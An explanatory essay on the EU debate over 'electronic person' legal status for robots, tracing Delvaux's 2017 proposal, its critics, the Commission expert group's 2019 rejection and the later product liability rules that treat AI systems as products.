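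Six days later, Leaders League published an interview in which she said there was "no way a robot should be treated like a human", because it "is and will remain a machine". She attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the legal concept.

Delvaux was right that Parliament had asked only for a study, as she had in her 2016 draft. Nevejans (2018), in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, told potential signatories that the resolution was "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". Below her signature, she quoted point (f) without its introductory request for a study. The letter itself also quotes it without that request and calls the point a recommendation.

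The request was less neutral than "only a study" suggests. Parliament wanted the study to help prepare a law, and in 2016 Delvaux had called the question of robots' legal status "more and more urgent". A reader who knew that the draft mentioned rights and obligations for robots, and payments to them, had reason to suspect that Delvaux favoured electronic person status. Nevejans knew the draft very well because she had analysed it for the committee Delvaux was reporting to.

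The complaint about partial reading does not fit every signatory either. One signatory, writing in a RENFORCE article, quoted paragraph 56 on human responsibility and described point (f) as something for the Commission to analyse. The signatory still thought Parliament should have drafted the point more cautiously and after much more thorough study of robotics.

The evidence for Delvaux's stated preference for risk management is mixed. Hansens cites paragraph 53 for it, but that paragraph leaves the choice between strict liability and risk management to the Commission. Delvaux had dropped strict liability as the general rule in her own amendments, and in January and February 2017 she presented the two approaches as equal options. In the Leaders League interview she called risk management, combined with compulsory insurance, her "favorite option" so far. Her position seems to have shifted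 gradually, and there is no sign that she invented the preference to answer the letter. But she had not stated it in her 2017 interviews and speech, when it might have reassured her critics.

The two approaches may also be more similar than they sound. In January 2017 she said that strict liability should fall on the manufacturer because he is "best placed to limit the damage". In 2018 she wanted a risk management approach, under which the person best placed to prevent the risk would be liable. For many accidents, that person would also be the manufacturer. Under either approach a human or a company would normally pay, so an electronic person would have little role.

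### Which objections survive

Human rights protect people because they are human. A company has legal personality but cannot vote, marry or claim citizenship, so Delvaux was right that electronic person status did not imply human rights. Objections that rest only on the difference between robots and people, like Charanzová's and Lebreton's, would apply equally to legal personality for companies.

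Sharkey's objection in Raconteur is partly of this kind. He thought it made "no sense" to hold computer code responsible when it doesn't understand what it has done. A company has no understanding either, beyond that of the people in it, and the responsibility in point (f) is only to pay for damage. The distinction doesn't affect his other worry, that companies could "slime out" of their duties to victims.

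The fear that one right would lead to others is harder to dismiss, because legal persons have some protection under human rights treaties. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". A robot with full legal personality might claim that protection for the money in its fund, though this would fall far short of a right to dignity or a salary.

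Lawmakers could limit the risk with what German lawyers call *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An article published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019) illustrates it with a company that is still being founded, which can make the contracts needed to found it and little else. Lawmakers would have to justify each right they add, rather than each right they withhold, as they would with full personality. The adopted point (f), which names a single obligation, would fit partial capacity better than the draft did.

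Several objections do not depend on whether robots would get rights. The signatories doubted the supposed gap in liability, and Nevejans thought insurance would serve victims better. The RENFORCE author added that Parliament's definition of autonomy, the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, is too loose to show which robots would qualify. Even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, could be said to take decisions. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The resolution relied on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows laws for the internal market, and he doubted that the article would easily support a new regime of civil law.

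Nevejans's warning about the word "person" also holds up, and the press coverage is the best evidence for it. Delvaux meant a limited financial arrangement, but the name led people to argue about dignity, souls and citizenship. If she had asked the Commission to study a registered fund for each robot instead, she would not have needed to assure people that robots are not human.

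## What the EU institutions did with the proposal

In a 2019 report, experts appointed by the Commission said they saw no need for electronic persons. Their two-page passage on the question is the closest thing to the study Parliament had requested. Parliament agreed with them in 2020, and the EU later extended manufacturers' liability instead.

### The Commission's first replies

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, spoke for the Commission in the plenary debate of February 2017. He said that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. The Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 product liability directive, and it wanted to learn from tests before designing a legal framework. He said Parliament's proposals needed broader consultation and in-depth analysis before the Commission could even decide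 whether new laws were necessary. According to Parliament's verbatim record, Moedas spoke twice and never mentioned electronic persons, although several members had attacked the idea between his speeches.

Delvaux raised electronic person status herself in the last speech of the debate, calling it "la question qui fâche", the question that makes people angry. She stressed that her report asked only for a study, and she was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that scholars were already publishing in books. She said she only wanted people to look at the question calmly, argue, listen and then decide.

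Parltrack lists the Commission's formal written reply as SP(2017)310. This is probably the paper of 16 May 2017 that the National Law Review, a legal news site, describes as a response to the resolution. The site's short summary mentions plans on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. It does not mention electronic persons, but it may have left them out for brevity. According to a later Commission staff paper, the Commission announced in May 2017 that it would consider adapting civil liability law to new technologies.

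The next opportunity to take up the proposal was the European Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018, which Nevejans had tried to influence with her open letter. The Commission acknowledged Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" on robotics in one sentence, and the strategy's passages on ethics, safety and liability do not mention electronic persons. The Commission did accept part of Delvaux's premise, that advanced robots may act in ways nobody envisaged when they went into operation. It promised guidance on the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules, both by mid-2019, and asked an expert group to help with the analysis.

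Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner, ruled out ever treating robots as humans when journalists questioned her that day, according to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*. Her answer addressed the fear of robot rights but not who would pay for accidents. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted more concrete action on liability. In *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), an article on Maastricht University's law blog, Konstantinos Amoiridis called the strategy a "blocking wall" to further discussion of the idea, "at least for now".

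### The expert group's reasons

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission Publishes Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its sixteen members worked independently, and their conclusions did not bind the Commission. The group addressed Parliament's request directly in its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019).

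The experts accepted that legal personality comes in different forms. The law may treat children differently from adults, and companies have only some of the rights people have. A robot could therefore, in theory, have obligations but no rights, which is close to what the adopted paragraph 59(f) describes. The experts thought this would be useless in practice, because a robot would need assets to pay damages.

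An electronic person would therefore need a fund, which would in effect cap its liability. Victims with unpaid claims would try to recover the rest from the people behind the robot, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". The experts added that robots would have to be able to acquire assets for their liability to mean much. Lawmakers would then have to decide what legal capacity robots had and how they could carry out transactions.

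The experts illustrated the problem with a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents in place of its operator. Somebody has to pay for the car's insurance or give it money. If there is too little money, victims will pursue whoever benefits from the car. If there is enough to match what they would receive under existing rules, the car's legal personality is "a mere formality".

This argument is strong against the text Parliament adopted, which described an electronic person with a duty to pay but no income. Restoring the sources of income in Delvaux's draft would not have solved the problem. Amoiridis suggested that the money robots earn could cover all the damage they cause, but a robot that injured someone in its first week of work would have earned almost nothing.

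The argument leaves out the convenience of having a single defendant, which could matter even if the amount of money stayed the same. The experts dealt with that separately, and wanted each firm to be liable for the whole loss where several firms jointly supply one system and the victim can't show which part failed. They also thought victims might claim directly from the insurer in situations similar to road traffic.

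*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, a 2019 report by a European Commission expert group, concluded that autonomous systems did not currently need legal personality for liability purposes. It mentioned ethical objections in a single sentence and did not rely on them. It took no position on whether an AI could one day sit on a company's board.

### Whether the experts closed the gap

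The experts partly agreed with Delvaux that there was a gap in liability law. They found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that machines' self-learning and limited predictability could make it hard to claim compensation even where it seemed justified. They disagreed with her about the remedy, arguing that harm caused by even a fully autonomous machine generally comes from a risk that the law can attribute to an existing person or company. Where it does not, they said, new laws aimed at individuals would work better than a new kind of legal person.

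This reasoning applies to the case Delvaux described. A delivery firm may not have been careless when its robot learned to cut a corner, but it chose to put the robot on the street and profits from it. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on the "operator", the person who controls the risk and benefits from the machine's use. If both the firm that uses the robot and the company that continuously updates its software count as operators, the one with more control over the risk should be liable.

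They proposed strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces and can cause serious harm, such as delivery robots. In one of their examples, a factory robot carrying heavy parts malfunctions, leaves the building and hits a passer-by, who should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault. They thought strict liability might not suit surgical or industrial robots that stay in one place, because these endanger fewer people, and contracts or workers' compensation schemes already protect those people. For machines that do the work of human assistants, they wanted the operator to be liable in the same way an employer is liable for a human assistant's conduct.

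The experts also wanted manufacturers to be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as the manufacturer still controls updates. Manufacturers would lose the "development risk" defence, which protects them when scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. If a machine failed to record essential data about its operation, courts would presume whatever the missing data should have proved, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

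The experts were more cautious than Delvaux about insurance and funds. They warned that insurers might refuse to cover unfamiliar risks, in which case a legal duty to insure would keep the technology off the market. They supported compensation funds for victims of uninsured or unidentified machines, citing point (b) of Parliament's list, and noted that point (c) went further by limiting the liability of those who paid into a fund.

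Bertolini, one of the experts whom Delvaux had credited with the idea of electronic personality, criticised the report in a 2021 article with Francesca Episcopo. They objected that it covered too many different technologies and relied mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing who is liable. The second objection is unfair to the proposal on operators, which would change who pays. It fits the proposals on presumptions and missing data better, because these help a victim only after a lawsuit has begun.

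Delvaux had said she wanted to make sure that a robot remained "a machine with a human backing it", as quoted in Maastricht University's article. The operator the experts described would be that human, or a company, with no need for an electronic person in between.

### Parliament's position in 2020

The experts were due to present their report to Delvaux's former committee on 9 January 2020. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* said the Commission might ignore the previous Parliament's calls for robots to have legal personality. In February 2020, the Commission called the existing safety and product liability framework "robust and reliable", but acknowledged that AI was changing many products.

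The new Parliament then dropped the idea. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack. In paragraph 7, Parliament said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

In the same paragraph, Parliament accepted that it might be impossible to trace a particular harm to a human decision. In 2017 it had treated this difficulty as a reason to study electronic persons. Now it proposed to make those who create, maintain or control the risk liable, even if nobody could reconstruct how the system reached its decision. In a separate resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, Parliament also rejected legal personality, arguing that it would weaken incentives for human creators.

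The liability resolution contained a draft regulation under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. They could not escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, which directly addressed Delvaux's concern. Their liability would be capped at 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage. Both claims in the earlier worked example would fall well within those limits, but a large accident might exceed them. Parliament had abandoned the electronic person but kept a cap on what victims could recover under strict liability.

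### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission did not take up Parliament's draft regulation. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, one to replace the 1985 product liability directive and another on fault-based claims. Only the first became law, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853.

The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. The company that develops an AI system is therefore a manufacturer and liable for its defects. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

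When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. In the delivery robot example, proof that the robot left the factory in good order would no longer protect the manufacturer if it still controlled the software that learned the dangerous route.

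Victims still bear the burden of proof, but the directive makes it easier to meet. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

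The law gives victims less protection than the experts proposed. It keeps the development risk defence, although member states may restrict it under certain conditions. It does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. Most importantly for the pedestrian, it does not make the delivery firm strictly liable for using the robot. If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the pedestrian would have to claim against the firm under national law, which in many cases means proving fault.

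Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so the 1985 rules will continue to govern older robots.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those remaining claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Victims would still have had to establish fault, with some help from presumptions, so the pedestrian would have had no claim under the directive against a delivery firm that had supervised its robot properly.

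The proposed AI Liability Directive left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the national governments, and it did so later that year. The directive would have made fault easier to prove but would still have required it, so the withdrawal was a limited loss to victims.

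### Delvaux's options in current EU law

Some of the options that Delvaux put forward now exist in part, mostly through laws that do not deal specifically with robots.

| Option | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | Manufacturers are liable without fault, but only for defective products. No general rule covers operators. |
| Compulsory insurance | Motor insurance is compulsory for most vehicles, including self-driving cars. No general duty covers robots. |
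| Compensation fund | Motor guarantee funds cover uninsured and unidentified vehicles. No EU fund covers robots in general. |
| Register | The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, provides for a public database of many high-risk systems. It does not link individual robots to a fund. |
| Legal status | None. |

The motor insurance rules cover only vehicles above certain speeds and weights, so a pavement robot that travels at walking pace falls outside them. The revised product liability directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Delvaux wanted a fund for these victims in 2018, and their protection still depends on where they live.

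### AI systems as products

Pizzetti, a law professor at the University of Milan, writes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025) that EU law treats even the most advanced AI systems as products with different levels of risk. It therefore keeps the traditional division between persons and things. Pizzetti thinks electronic personality could still return outside the EU. He mentions Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia said it had made a citizen, and Diella, an AI system that Albania named a minister. These cases are weak precedents for Delvaux's proposal because neither was meant to compensate accident victims.

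Pizzetti argues for an intermediate category, "legal agentivity", for systems that can act autonomously in legal transactions but remain products. This category is closer to the second half of paragraph 59(f), on robots that deal independently with third parties, than to the first half, on damage. The expert group considered only liability, so it had left most questions about such dealings open. Pizzetti would still reserve full personhood for human beings, whose equal dignity he thinks machines cannot share.
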